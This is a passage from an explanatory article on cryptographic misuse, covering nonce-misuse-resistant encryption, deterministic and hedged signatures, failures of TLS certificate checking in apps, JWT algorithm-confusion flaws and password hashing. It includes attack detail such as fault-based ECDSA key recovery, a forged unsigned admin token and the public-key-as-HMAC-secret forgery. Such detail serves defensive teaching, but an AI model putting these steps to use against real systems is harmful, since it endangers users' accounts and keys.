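The designers also fixed a weakness that the usual definition of security doesn't cover. In 2016 Daniel Bleichenbacher pointed out that in an earlier version, an attacker who controlled the main key could force the polynomial's key to be zero. The tag would then not depend on the associated data, which would be a problem for an app that used secret associated data to prove who had sent a message. No AEAD scheme promises to support that use, but Gueron and colleagues wanted theirs to withstand "plausible misuse", so they changed it to derive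 a new polynomial key for each nonce.

This protection slows encryption. The tag depends on the whole message and encryption cannot start without the tag, so the sender has to go through the message twice. Gueron and colleagues report that on large processors, encryption runs at about two-thirds of AES-GCM's speed, and decryption of messages of a few kilobytes is about 5 percent slower. On small devices, the number of AES operations is a better guide to the slowdown. With 128-bit keys, a message of p blocks takes p + 5 operations instead of p + 1, which triples the work for a one-block message but adds only about 4 percent for one of 1,500 bytes.

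AES-GCM lets the sender transmit the start of a message before reading the end, but AES-GCM-SIV does not. Developers can split a long file into separately encrypted pieces, but they must then ensure that nobody can reorder or drop them. The receiver can check the tag only against the decrypted message, so software must hold back the plaintext until the check succeeds. AES-GCM has the same rule, but its receiver can check the ciphertext before decrypting it. Although AES-GCM-SIV makes nonce reuse less dangerous, it makes this rule harder to follow, because a developer working on a device with little memory might be tempted to release the plaintext early.

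Gueron and colleagues advise against deliberately repeating nonces, partly because repetition reveals when messages are identical. Random nonces also give nearly every message new keys, so a sender can safely encrypt far more than with AES-GCM. Fixing the nonce removes this benefit because the derived keys are always the same.

Some designers fix the nonce anyway. *ACE-GF* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that encrypts a random secret under a password-derived key, always with the same public nonce. This seems to do little harm because, in the general design, each encrypted secret has its own random salt and therefore its own key, and random secrets almost never coincide. Rogaway and Shrimpton showed earlier that deterministic encryption loses essentially nothing when the plaintext contains a random key. This reasoning would not cover a developer who copied the fixed nonce into a program that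 encrypts predictable messages such as "open" and "closed".

### Signatures without fresh random numbers

ECDSA signers don't need fresh random numbers if they compute the secret number k from the private key and the message. *Deterministic Usage of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (Pornin, 2013), known as RFC 6979, standardised a way to do this. The signer hashes the message and feeds the hash and the private key into a generator built from HMAC, a keyed hash. If the output isn't between 1 and n − 1, the signer discards it and takes the next one, which avoids the sort of bias that exposed PuTTY's keys.

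Two different messages get unrelated values of k. Signing the same message twice gives the same k and the same signature, so an attacker gains no second equation. Outsiders can't predict k because they don't know the private key. Existing software accepts the signatures without being modified.

EdDSA, a newer signature scheme, includes this approach in its specification. In Ed25519, its most common form, the signer hashes the private key to get two values. The first serves the same purpose as d in ECDSA. The signer hashes the second together with the message to produce the secret number. This second hash is 512 bits long, about twice the length the number needs, so reducing it to the right range leaves no bias that an attacker could use.

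A deterministic signer still needs good random numbers to create the private key, so eMudhra's keys would have been just as easy to find with either scheme. But the signer needs random numbers only once, and a tester can check the signing code by comparing its output with published examples, which is impossible if every signature is different.

### Faults and hedged signatures

Repeating a computation exactly can help an attacker who is able to disturb the hardware. Suppose the attacker gets a device to sign the same message twice with deterministic ECDSA. During the second run, the attacker briefly lowers the supply voltage, and the device miscalculates the point kG. It gets r′ instead of r and uses it in the rest of the calculation. The two signatures satisfy

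s·k = z + r·d

s′·k = z + r′·d

Since k is the same in both, the attacker can solve for the private key:

d = z·(s − s′)/(r·s′ − r′·s) mod n

The small example from earlier had n = 101, z = 20, r = 45 and s = 31. If the fault changes r to 46, the device outputs s′ = 93. The attacker computes s − s′ = −62 ≡ 39 and r·s′ − r′·s = 2759 ≡ 32. Dividing by 32 is the same as multiplying by 60, so d = 20 × 39 × 60 = 46,800 ≡ 37, which is the private key. The second signature is invalid, but the attacker only has to see it. With a random k, the second equation would contain a new unknown and the attack would fail.

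*Hedged ECDSA and EdDSA Signatures* (Preuß Mattsson, Thormarker and Ruohomaa, 2025) describes this attack as a particular concern for smartcards and small embedded devices, which an attacker may be able to hold and manipulate. Attackers don't always need physical access. Rowhammer flips bits in memory that a program should not be able to change, and Plundervolt causes faults through a processor's own voltage controls. The attack is harder against protocols such as TLS and SSH, which include a random number in what they sign, so an attacker can't easily get two signatures on the same message.

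Determinism also helps an attacker who measures a device's power use or timing, because the attacker can average repeated runs of the same calculation to reduce noise. But random numbers don't guarantee safety either. In 2019, researchers recovered private keys from several implementations of randomized ECDSA by measuring how long signing took.

Preuß Mattsson and colleagues recommend hedged signatures wherever such attacks are a concern. The signer computes k from the private key, the message and a fresh random string Z. If Z is random, signing the same message twice gives different values of k, and the fault attack above fails. If the random number generator breaks and Z repeats, k still differs between messages, and the signer is no worse off than with RFC 6979. An attacker therefore needs both a broken generator and a well-timed fault. Hedging doesn't necessarily stop a fault that makes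 the processor skip an instruction, and the signer must keep Z secret.

Signatures that several parties produce jointly need fresh randomness for a similar reason. If one party derives its secret number from the message alone while another changes its contribution, the first party's number appears in two different equations.

OpenSSL and libsodium already contain hedged constructions, and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature scheme, uses hedging by default. The EdDSA specification is an obstacle to hedging because adding randomness to the calculation violates it. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues wrote their draft for the Internet Research Task Force partly to change that. The draft they published in March 2025 expired that September, with "TODO" in place of test examples. It was still expired in May 2026, although the research group had not formally abandoned it.

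### Longer nonces and new keys

Designers can also reduce misuse by making nonces long enough that random ones practically never repeat. With 24-byte nonces, a sender could encrypt about 2⁸⁰ messages before the chance of a repeat reached NIST's ceiling of 2⁻³², compared with about 2³² messages for the usual 12 bytes. AES-GCM accepts longer nonces, but it uses the same key for every message, so the limit on data per key still applies.

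Extended-nonce schemes avoid this by deriving a new key from part of the nonce. *Double Nonce Derive Key AES-GCM (DNDK-GCM)* (Gueron, 2025) proposes a scheme in which the sender combines the first 15 bytes of a 24-byte nonce with a root key to derive a fresh 32-byte key. The remaining nine bytes, padded with three zero bytes, become the nonce for ordinary AES-GCM. One root key can protect up to 2⁶⁴ bytes. XChaCha20-Poly1305 and XAES-256-GCM also take 24-byte nonces, but they derive the new key from 16 and 12 bytes of the nonce, respectively.

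None of the three is an internet standard. The draft for XChaCha20-Poly1305 expired in 2020, though libsodium and other libraries support the scheme. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda published XAES-256-GCM in 2024, using NIST-approved components. Gueron's September 2025 draft for DNDK-GCM was due to expire in March 2026.

These schemes suit a developer who has a working random-number generator but no reliable place to store a counter. They help much less if the developer's code always passes zero as the nonce, because every message then uses the same derived key and the same AES-GCM nonce, which exposes the keystream and H as before.

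GCM-SST, by contrast, is designed mainly to make short authentication tags safe. In *Galois Counter Mode with Strong Secure Tags (GCM-SST)*, Campagna, Maximov and Preuß Mattsson (2026) use the first three blocks of each message's keystream as keys for its tag. Repeating a nonce still exposes the two messages that share it, but no longer endangers the rest. Bozhko calls this nonce-misuse resilience, as distinct from the stronger nonce-misuse resistance of AES-GCM-SIV.

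| Scheme | Two different messages with the same nonce | Other messages under the key | Can the sender stream a message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-GCM | XOR of plaintexts leaks | Forgery becomes possible | Yes |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | XOR of plaintexts leaks | Unaffected | Yes |
| GCM-SST | XOR of plaintexts leaks | Unaffected | Yes |
| DNDK-GCM, random nonces | XOR of plaintexts leaks | Unaffected | Yes |
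| AES-GCM-SIV | Only that they differ | Unaffected | No |

The new schemes have different usage conditions. Gueron and colleagues recommend random nonces for AES-GCM-SIV, and Gueron prefers them for DNDK-GCM. Campagna and colleagues forbid random nonces for GCM-SST and require the receiver to reject repeated messages. A developer who switches from one improved version of GCM to another without reading the specification could easily violate a usage condition.

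The mobile-phone standards body 3GPP has standardised GCM-SST with three ciphers, including AES with 256-bit keys. The separate internet draft had reached its 21st revision by July 2026.

### Why AES-GCM remains the default

Deterministic signatures have spread faster than misuse-resistant encryption, partly because a signer can adopt RFC 6979 without any change to the verifier. Moving from AES-GCM to AES-GCM-SIV requires both ends to switch together, because the two schemes produce incompatible ciphertexts.

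Download figures for Rust packages give a rough idea of the difference in use. In May 2025, programmers and automated systems were downloading RustCrypto's *RFC6979 Deterministic Signatures* about 3.7 million times a month. A year earlier, they were downloading RustCrypto's *AES-GCM-SIV (Misuse-Resistant Authenticated Encryption Cipher)* about 190,000 times a month. Only nine of the 2,352 packages that used the signature library depended on it directly. The rest got it through another package, so many of their developers may have used deterministic signatures without deciding to.

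NIST's current signature standard, FIPS 186-5 (2023), allows EdDSA and both deterministic and randomized ECDSA. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues note that the standard warns about attacks that use faults or power measurements, but accepts that deterministic ECDSA may be desirable on devices without good randomness. NIST has not approved AES-GCM-SIV, which rules it out for many products sold to the US government. Its specification is an informational document, not an internet standard, though OpenSSL has supported the scheme since version 3.2.

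Major protocols such as TLS 1.3 and QUIC have less need for AES-GCM-SIV. Both require AEAD but don't let developers choose the nonce, so the slower encryption would protect against a mistake that developers seldom get the chance to make. The case for AES-GCM-SIV is stronger for stored data, for several machines that share a key, and for devices that may lose their counter when the power fails.

NIST plans to provide misuse resistance through what it calls accordions, ciphers that treat a message of any length as a single block, so that changing one bit of the message scrambles the entire ciphertext. Rogaway and Shrimpton had proved that such a cipher provides authenticated encryption if the sender adds a run of zeros to the message before encrypting it and the receiver checks for them after decrypting.

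## Apps that encrypt without checking who is at the other end

Misuse-resistant encryption can't protect a message if the app has agreed on the key with an attacker. To prevent this, a TLS server presents a certificate, and the client (the app or browser that opened the connection) must check it before sending anything secret. Browsers generally check certificates well, but in 2012 two groups of researchers found that a lot of other software did not.

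### What the client has to check

Suppose a banking app connects to bank.example. The server sends a certificate containing a name, a public key, a period of validity and a CA's signature. It usually sends the certificates of any intermediate CAs too. The app then has three main checks to make:

1. **The chain.** Each certificate needs a valid signature from the CA above it, up to a root CA that the device already trusts. Every certificate above the server's must also carry a mark that allows its owner to sign others. Otherwise, anyone with an ordinary website certificate could issue one for the bank.
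2. **The dates.** No certificate in the chain may have expired.
3. **The name.** The certificate must contain the name that the app asked for, bank.example.

The server also has to prove that it holds the matching private key, so an attacker can't impersonate the bank with just a copy of its certificate.

An interceptor must first get between the app and the bank, for example by running a Wi-Fi hotspot. They then answer in the bank's place with their own certificate. If the app accepts it, the interceptor opens a second connection to the real bank and passes messages between the two. Both connections are properly encrypted, but the interceptor has the keys to both and can read or change everything.

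If an app skips one check, the interceptor can use a certificate that passes the other. If the app doesn't check who signed the certificate, the interceptor can make a self-signed one, which is signed with its own key instead of a CA's, and put the bank's name in it. A trusted CA should refuse to sign that certificate, but it will sign one for a domain that the interceptor owns, and an app that doesn't check the name will accept it.

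| Interceptor's certificate | App checks chain and name | App checks only the chain | App checks only the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-signed, with the bank's name | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Self-signed, with another name | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| From a trusted CA, for the interceptor's own domain | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |

Ignoring the dates is less dangerous, because the interceptor would still need the private key of an old certificate for the bank.

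### Payment software, cloud tools and chat programs

Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues tested non-browser software on Linux, Windows, Android and iOS for *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012). They redirected each program's connections to a laptop that presented the three kinds of certificate in the table. The third was a genuine certificate for the domain AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us. If a program connected anyway, they examined its code to find out why.

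The failures included the Android app of Chase, a large US bank, and the chat programs Trillian and AIM. Amazon's Java tools for managing rented servers were also vulnerable, as were the Amazon and PayPal libraries that online shops used to send customers' payment details. In four popular shopping-cart programs, nearly all the payment modules had the checks switched off. The study doesn't give a failure rate, but it shows that the problem existed even in software whose developers had strong reasons to care about security.

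For the most part, the TLS libraries underneath worked correctly. Georgiev and colleagues mainly blamed their APIs, which left developers to assemble a secure connection from low-level parts:

- Java's low-level TLS interface checked the name only if a certain field said "HTTPS" or "LDAP". If the field was empty, it skipped the check without an error. An old version of Apache HttpClient, a widely used Java library, used this interface and added no name check of its own. Amazon's server tools inherited the fault through another library.
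- OpenSSL could report a successful connection while recording a certificate error elsewhere, which the program had to ask for separately. Trillian never asked.
- GnuTLS, another TLS library, returned a negative number for some errors but zero for others, including an untrusted signer. The text browser Lynx looked for the untrusted signer only when the number was negative, so it never found one.

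Some developers wrote their own checks and got them wrong. Apache Libcloud, a library for managing cloud services, checked whether the requested name contained the certificate's name, so it accepted a certificate for oogle.com when connecting to google.com.

### A setting where "true" meant almost no check

The clearest example of a confusing API was in cURL, a popular library for transferring data. It had two similarly named settings. VERIFYPEER controlled the chain check and was either true or false, but VERIFYHOST, which controlled the name check, took a number:

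| VERIFYHOST | What cURL required |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The certificate contains some name |
| 2 | The certificate contains the name of the requested server |

The default was 2, but Amazon's PHP payment library set both options to "true", which PHP converts to 1 where a number is expected.

An interceptor could then present the certificate for AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us. It passed the chain check because a real CA had signed it, and it passed the name check because that check only required the certificate to contain a name. The library would still have rejected a self-signed certificate, so a developer who tested it with one might have concluded that everything worked.

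PayPal made the same mistake while trying to fix another. Its earlier PHP library set both options to "false", and the April 2012 version changed them to "true". Deleting the two lines would have been safe, because the defaults were correct.

Georgiev and colleagues called the interface "almost perversely bad". That October, cURL's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, replied on the project's mailing list that, as he understood it, the remark rested entirely on this one option taking three values instead of two (Stenberg, 2012). But the option was enough to disable the name check in programs whose developers had meant to turn it on. The next month, cURL's developers released a version that rejected the value 1 and kept the option's existing setting, normally 2. Since 2019, cURL has treated 1 as 2. Programs with the faulty line became safe once they used a newer cURL, so cURL's developers could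 correct this misuse in the library itself.

### Phone apps

The other 2012 study, *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android* by Sascha Fahl and colleagues, examined 13,500 popular free Android apps. An automated search found that 1,074, or 8 percent, contained code that accepted every certificate or every name.

Such code doesn't always run. Jon Oberheide of Duo Security told Threatpost that many apps use it only in a debugging mode. Fahl and colleagues therefore attacked 100 of the suspect apps by hand and succeeded with 41. They captured logins for bank accounts, PayPal, American Express and Facebook, among others. They also sent false virus signatures to an antivirus app, which made it report harmless apps as viruses or stop detecting viruses. Users had installed the 41 apps between 40 million and 185 million times.

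Apple's review of apps submitted to its store did not prevent the problem. Fahl, Harbach and colleagues intercepted the traffic of 1,009 iPhone apps for a second study, *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World* (2013). Of the 697 apps that used TLS, 98 (14 percent) accepted a false certificate and leaked sensitive information.

### Why developers switch the checks off

Fahl and colleagues wrote to the 78 developers responsible for 82 vulnerable apps on the two platforms. Thirty-nine replied and 14 agreed to an interview. Five of the 14 had used test servers with self-signed certificates, which a correct app rejects. To stop the error messages, they had made their apps accept any certificate, sometimes with code copied from a forum, and then forgot to remove that code before release. Georgiev and colleagues suspected the same cause at Chase, whose app still contained the call to the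 proper check, but in code that could never run.

Two of the five did not see the danger even after the researchers explained it. One had examined the app's traffic with Wireshark, a program that displays network packets, and found it properly encrypted. The test was competent, but it only showed what a passive eavesdropper would see, whereas an interceptor who takes part in the connection has the key and can decrypt the traffic.

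Other developers meant to use self-signed certificates in the released app, because CAs charged for theirs or because customers ran servers with self-signed ones. (Free certificates have been widely available since about 2016.) An app can do this safely by pinning, which means accepting only a certificate or CA that the developer has specified in advance. But pinning required custom code, and accepting every certificate was much easier. One developer did so because some users had blogs with self-signed certificates and Android offered no ready-made warning to show them. This exposed all the app's users, including those whose servers had proper certificates.

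Several iPhone developers had written no faulty code themselves. One had relied on a popular networking library that left certificate checks off by default.

Three months after warning 78 developers about the flaw, Fahl and colleagues found that 51 had not fixed their apps. The developers they had interviewed were more likely to fix the problem (nine of 14 did), though people willing to be interviewed may also have been more willing to fix it.

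### What Google changed

Fahl and colleagues concluded that developers should configure TLS instead of programming it. They built a version of Android in which apps could not replace the system's checks. A developer could turn the checks off for one app on their own phone without affecting anyone else's phone.

Google adopted part of this idea in 2016 with Android 7. An app can now include a settings file that pins certificates, adds a CA or trusts a test server's certificate. Settings in the file's debugging section apply only to test versions of the app, which Google Play does not accept, so leaving those settings in is harmless. Android 7 also stopped trusting CAs that the phone's user had added, unless the app's settings allowed them. In 2018 Android 9 blocked unencrypted connections by default. But Google kept the old programming interfaces, so developers could still write code that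 accepted every certificate.

Between May 2016 and March 2017, Google announced that its Play store would block apps with three kinds of faulty validation code.

Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2020), in *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, tested Google Play's screening by submitting deliberately insecure apps, which they withdrew as soon as Google accepted them. Google Play accepted 16 of the 18 variants, including one with a certificate check named TrustAllTrustManager that did nothing. The store blocked an app that ignored every certificate error in an embedded web page, but accepted it once the researchers put the same code behind a debugging switch.

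A study of the settings files in 1.3 million free apps found that only 99,212 had custom settings, and 88.87 percent of those weakened Android's defaults. Only 0.67 percent used pinning.

Developers who are content with the defaults have little reason to write a settings file, so the 88.87 percent figure comes largely from developers who wanted an exception. Apps with weakened files made up about 6.6 percent of all the apps studied, although another 174,369 apps allowed unencrypted connections through an older setting. Most of the weakened files left certificate checks unchanged but allowed plain HTTP, which has no encryption and therefore no certificate to check, while 8.67 percent restored trust in CAs added by the user. Developers who used the file instead of code could not make the worst choice, accepting every certificate, because the file has no option for it.

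Allowing HTTP can still do serious harm, because even a passive eavesdropper can read the traffic. Oltrogge and colleagues monitored 20 apps that allowed it and seemed likely to handle sensitive data, and 11 of them sent login details unencrypted. Developers often allowed HTTP unnecessarily. In 8,935 apps, they had allowed it for a server that also supported HTTPS.

### Interception tests in 2025

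Faulty validation code remained common after Google's changes. Oltrogge and colleagues used an automated search on 15,000 Google Play apps and found it in 5,511, or 36.7 percent. They could not determine from the search whether the code ever ran.

The largest recent test avoided this uncertainty by attacking running apps. In April 2025, Yang, Huang and colleagues (*Okara*, 2026) used a program to tap through 37,349 popular apps while another tried to intercept their connections. The second program used a certificate from an untrusted CA, then a genuine one for the wrong domain. At least one attack worked on 3.19 percent of the apps from Google Play and 39.40 percent of those from AppChina, a Chinese app store.

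The true shares are probably higher, because the program tapped at random and missed parts of many apps. In a trial on 100 apps, random tapping found only 58 to 74 percent of the vulnerable apps that researchers had identified by hand. Even so, the gap between 3.19 percent and 36.7 percent suggests that much of the faulty code in Google Play apps seldom or never runs.

It is less clear why the two stores differ so much. Google's rules may have helped, but the samples also differed. About 30 percent of the Google Play apps were simulation, action, puzzle or racing games, which were vulnerable less often than other apps, while none of AppChina's ten largest categories was for games.

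Newer versions of TLS don't solve the problem. TLS 1.3 took the choice of nonce away from developers, but the client still decides whether to accept a certificate, and 79 percent of the vulnerable connections used TLS 1.3.

Usually only some of a vulnerable app's connections were vulnerable. The median share was about 10 percent for vulnerable apps from AppChina and 8 percent for those from Google Play. One reason is that apps contain code from many sources. Yang and colleagues traced 41 percent of the vulnerabilities they analysed to third-party libraries. A library can also endanger connections that it did not open. *Racing for TLS Certificate Validation* (Pourali, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how code in one part of an app often replaces the default checks for the whole app, which the paper calls validation hijacking. An app may therefore lose Android's default protection even if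 its developer has written no validation code.

Yang and colleagues tested 100 popular vulnerable apps by hand and found that 39 exposed connections for logging in or managing accounts, 27 exposed downloads of program code, and 13 exposed financial transactions. They also tested older versions of 100 vulnerable apps, going back up to five years, and found that the median app had been vulnerable for 1,384 days. Only 13 percent had fixed the problem, after a median of 330 days.

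## JSON Web Tokens that choose how they are verified

Many web services identify users with a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed text that a server issues when a user logs in. The user's browser or app sends the token with every later request, and the server reads the user's identity and permissions from it. The server must therefore check the signature before relying on anything in the token. McLean (2015), in *Critical vulnerabilities in JSON Web Token libraries*, showed that many libraries let the token's sender decide how, or whether, the library checked the signature.

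### What a token contains

A JWT has three parts, separated by periods. The header names the algorithm, the payload contains claims such as "role: admin", and the signature covers both. The issuer encodes each part in letters, digits, dashes and underscores so that the token can be included in a web address. This encoding is not encryption, so anyone who has a token can read and edit it. Only the signature can reveal an edit.

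The "alg" header field names the algorithm, often HS256 or RS256. HS256 uses the keyed hash HMAC to produce an authentication tag, although the JWT standard calls the tag a signature. RS256 produces an RSA signature.

| | HS256 | RS256 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer signs with | A shared secret key | A private key |
| Recipient checks with | The same secret key | The matching public key |
| Who can forge a token with the recipient's key? | Anyone who has it | Nobody |

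RS256 suits a login service whose tokens many other companies check, because the service can publish its public key. With HS256, every company that could check a token could also create one.

### Tokens with no signature

The standard also defines the algorithm "none", for tokens that something else already protects. It is one of only two algorithms that every implementation must support, the other being HS256. Some libraries treated a token marked "none" as if they had verified its signature, so an attacker could send this:

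`eyJhbGciOiJub25lIn0.eyJyb2xlIjoiYWRtaW4ifQ.`

The first part decodes to `{"alg":"none"}` and the second to `{"role":"admin"}`. Nothing follows the last period because the signature is empty.

When McLean wrote, most libraries already rejected "none" if the caller had supplied a key. McLean considered this a sensible precaution but thought it did not fix the underlying problem, because the attacker could still choose among the other algorithms.

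### A public key used as a secret

Most of the libraries McLean examined had a function that took a token and a key. It worked roughly like this:

```
verify(token, key):
    if token.alg is "RS256":
        valid = check_rsa_signature(token, key)
    if token.alg is "HS256":
        valid = (hmac(key, token.header_and_claims) = token.signature)
    if valid: return token.claims
    else: report an error
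```

A server that expects RS256 tokens calls `verify(token, rsa_public_key)`. To forge a token, an attacker does the following:

1. The attacker obtains the server's public key.
2. The attacker writes whatever claims they like, with a header that names HS256.
3. The attacker computes the HMAC of the header and claims, using the text of the public key as the secret, and attaches the result as the signature.

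The server then calls its verification function as usual. The function reads HS256 from the header, computes the same HMAC with the same public key, and accepts the token. The hardest part for the attacker is reproducing the key exactly as the server stores it, including the line breaks.

RSA and HMAC both work as designed here. HMAC's guarantee assumes a secret key, but the function gave it a public one. The function violated the condition that a key belongs to one algorithm, which the verifier must choose before any token arrives. The app developer had passed the correct key to the only function available, so the misuse was mainly the library author's.

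McLean proposed adding a third argument for the algorithm. In current libraries this is usually a list, as in `verify(token, key, allowed=["RS256"])`. The list doesn't protect a server that allows both algorithms and passes the same key for either. Typed keys protect such a server because the library stores the key as an object marked "RSA public key", and its HMAC function rejects that object. McLean also recommended a separate key for each algorithm, which a server can look up by key ID, another header field.

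McLean wanted the standard to drop the "alg" field. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the JWT standard in May 2015, two months after McLean's article, and kept both the field and its "none" value.

### New rules and new attacks

In February 2020 the IETF published RFC 8725, a set of best practices for JWTs. Under it, libraries should let callers restrict the algorithms and should use each key with exactly one of them. Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, who wrote RFC 8725, have since drafted a replacement, *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (2026), and version 10 appeared on 21 August 2026. The draft keeps the earlier advice and also covers attacks discovered since.

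One of these attacks worked against libraries that used a list of forbidden algorithms to block "none". The check against the list was case-sensitive, but the libraries ignored case when they later read the algorithm name, so an attacker could write "noNE" to bypass the check. The draft therefore recommends a list of allowed algorithms, because nobody can anticipate every spelling of a forbidden one.

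Another attack uses encrypted tokens. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, so decrypting it does not prove who sent it, but some libraries did not distinguish between decrypting a token and verifying its signature. The security company AIONCLOUD describes a 2026 case in the Java library pac4j-jwt. An attacker who had the server's public key could put an unsigned token inside an encrypted one, and the library might accept it without checking for a signature.

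A third problem arises because JSON Web Signature (JWS), the signing format beneath JWT, can be written either in the compact form with periods or as a JSON object with labelled fields. If an app verifies a message as a JSON object but then extracts the claims by splitting the text at its periods, an attacker can make it verify one set of claims and read another. JWTs must use the compact form, so the draft tells recipients to reject any token that contains braces or quotation marks.

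The draft also covers tokens that can overload a server, either by requiring a huge number of hash computations or by expanding to an enormous size after decryption. Sheffer and colleagues recommend limiting both, for example by capping hash iterations at about 1.2 million.

The rule on "none" has become stricter too. RFC 8725 said that libraries *should* not accept it unless the caller asked for it, and the draft says they *must* not. A separate IETF draft would deprecate "none".

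### The flaws come back

Authlib, a Python library for building login systems, had the public-key flaw nine years after McLean described it. GitLab's *CVE-2024-37568* (2024) records that versions before 1.3.1 would use any public key as an HMAC secret unless the developer specified an algorithm.

The same flaw turned up in June 2026 in Keycloak, a widely used login server. According to Red Hat's bug report, the attack worked only if the attacker had valid client credentials and the administrator had entered the public key by hand without specifying the algorithm. Keycloak had a setting for the algorithm but left it unset by default.

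LibJWT, a library for C programs, had a worse version of this flaw. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41315 · Benmcollins · Libjwt* (2026), it accepted an RSA key for an HS256 token if the key did not name its algorithm, which the key format allows. LibJWT then computed the HMAC with an empty key, so an attacker did not need the public key to forge a token. The key's type was available to LibJWT, but the library did not check that it suited the algorithm.

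Authlib also began accepting "none" again. The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-7WC2-QXGW-G8GG* (2026), reports that after a user upgraded from version 1.5.2, Authlib accepted a forged token in their tests that the old version had rejected. The user had not changed their own code, and the release notes did not make clear that they needed to. In the advisory's demonstration, Authlib accepted an unsigned token even when the key was labelled for RS256. The maintainers fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-28802, in version 1.6.7 in March 2026.

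Later that month they fixed CVE-2026-27962, which let a token supply the key used to verify it. A JWS header can contain a public key, and Authlib used that key if the app provided none. An attacker could therefore sign a token with their own private key and put the matching public key in the header.

An app developer could easily verify a token without a key by accident. Many apps give Authlib a function that looks up the key ID and returns the corresponding key. If an attacker invented an ID, the function correctly returned nothing, and Authlib then used the attacker's key without reporting an error. The advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-287* (2026) reproduces, calls this "a library issue, not just a developer mistake". The flaw affected every version before 1.6.9, and the simplest fix was to delete two lines of code.

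In September, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported CVE-2026-96760. According to the description in Intruder's *CVE-2026-96760* (2026), Authlib could return the contents of a JWS message as verified without checking a signature or requiring a key. The JSON form of JWS allows several signatures on one message, and the attacker sent an empty list of signatures. A program that rejects a message only when it finds an invalid signature in the list will accept a message whose list is empty.

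An app was vulnerable only if it accepted this form of JWS through the affected functions. Antipov (2026), in *Authlib проверяет, можно ли вам доверять* ("Authlib checks whether you can be trusted"), reports that CERT/CC received no statement from the maintainer and that no fix was available at disclosure. A sister library, joserfc, already rejected empty lists. Authlib's fix probably followed soon after, since CraftedSignal, which collects security advisories, lists only versions before 1.9.0 as vulnerable, and version 1.9.1 came out on 14 October. According to Authlib's changelog, version 1.9.1 fixed a different flaw, in which the library accepted an empty HMAC key and so let anyone forge HS256 tokens.

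### Forged administrator tokens at WSO2

Attackers have tried to exploit a similar flaw in WSO2 API Manager, a product that controls who can send requests to a company's internal systems. WSO2 (2026) disclosed in May that an attacker could bypass the login check with a token that named an unsupported algorithm. The software accepted such tokens when it should have rejected them. The company rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and released fixes for API Manager versions 4.1.0 to 4.6.0 and three related products.

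Four months later, on 13 September, the security company watchTowr caught forged tokens with administrator privileges on its honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers. A watchTowr researcher quoted in The Hacker News' *Active Exploitation Attempts Target WSO2 API Manager JWT Bypass* (2026) suspected that the attackers wanted the credentials and secrets of every app registered with the product. They could also have used the product to intercept data on its way to internal systems. Honeypots can reveal attempted attacks, but not how many real companies attackers have broken into. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 24 September and set a deadline of 27 September for fixing it (GCVE, 2026).

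### Should a message name its algorithm?

McLean argued that a server should already know which algorithm its tokens use, in which case the "alg" field is redundant. A server that doesn't know has to read the algorithm from a message it has not yet verified.

PASETO (Platform-Agnostic Security Tokens), which Scott Arciszewski introduced in 2018, offers far less choice. Each token begins with a version and a purpose, which together determine the algorithm. For example, "v4.public" always means an Ed25519 signature, and "v4.local" always means encryption with a shared key. There is no "none" option. An attacker can still change "public" to "local", and a library that treated keys as plain bytes could then use a public key as a shared secret, as in McLean's attack. PASETO's specification prevents this by requiring libraries to tie each key to one version and purpose, so its safety depends on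 this rule as well as on the shorter list of algorithms.

Sheffer and colleagues say that JWTs name their algorithm in the "alg" field to make it easier to change, and they require apps to be able to adopt new algorithms as old ones weaken. The move to post-quantum cryptography shows why this is needed. A JWT issuer can adopt a new algorithm once it has a registered name and libraries support it, whereas PASETO's designers would have to define a new version.

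A service can change algorithms without letting the token specify which one to use. Suppose a login service wants to replace RS256 with a post-quantum signature. It publishes a new key with a new ID, and each recipient stores that key together with its algorithm. For a few weeks, recipients accept tokens under either key, always using the algorithm stored with that key, and then they delete the old one. Until they do, anyone who can break RS256 can forge tokens, but accepting two versions of PASETO during a migration would carry the same kind of risk. The need to migrate is therefore a good reason to let recipients change their own settings, but not to let senders decide how recipients verify a message.

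The draft comes close to this arrangement. It keeps the field but has libraries check it against the algorithm associated with the key, a use McLean had also accepted.

Removing the field would have prevented the flaws in Keycloak and WSO2, as well as Authlib's renewed acceptance of "none". It would not have stopped Authlib from trusting a key inside the token or accepting an empty list of signatures. Those two flaws came from other options in the format, so the stronger complaint against JWT is that it has too many options. A signed PASETO token, by contrast, always has exactly one signature.

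Many developers cannot switch to PASETO because OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, requires JWTs for the tokens that identify users. An app that accepts these logins has to verify JWTs safely.

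## Passwords stored with the wrong primitive

A service that runs its own logins, instead of accepting tokens from another company, has to store data it can check passwords against. If someone steals that data, it should not help them work out the passwords. Many people use one password on several sites, so a recovered password may also open their accounts elsewhere.

A hash function hides only inputs that are hard to guess, so it does not protect many of the passwords people choose. It seems suitable because the service can store only the digest of each password, hash whatever a user types at login, and compare the two. The service never needs to reverse a digest, so there is no key to steal. However, a thief who copies the digests can hash one guess after another and look for matches. The service can lock an account after ten wrong attempts at its login page, but it cannot limit guesses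 against a stolen copy.

### Guessing with one graphics card

Designers make general-purpose hash functions such as SHA-1 fast because programs use them on large files and long streams of messages. That speed also lets a password thief test guesses quickly. In *GeForce RTX 5090*, a 2025 thread on the forum for Hashcat, a password-cracking program, users posted a rate of about 70 billion SHA-1 guesses a second for that gaming card. More expensive hardware is not necessarily faster at cracking passwords. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that the same card outperformed two data-centre models.

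Suppose a password has eight characters, each a lower-case letter or a digit. There are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, such passwords, and one card can try them all in

2.8 × 10¹² / (7 × 10¹⁰ per second) = 40 seconds

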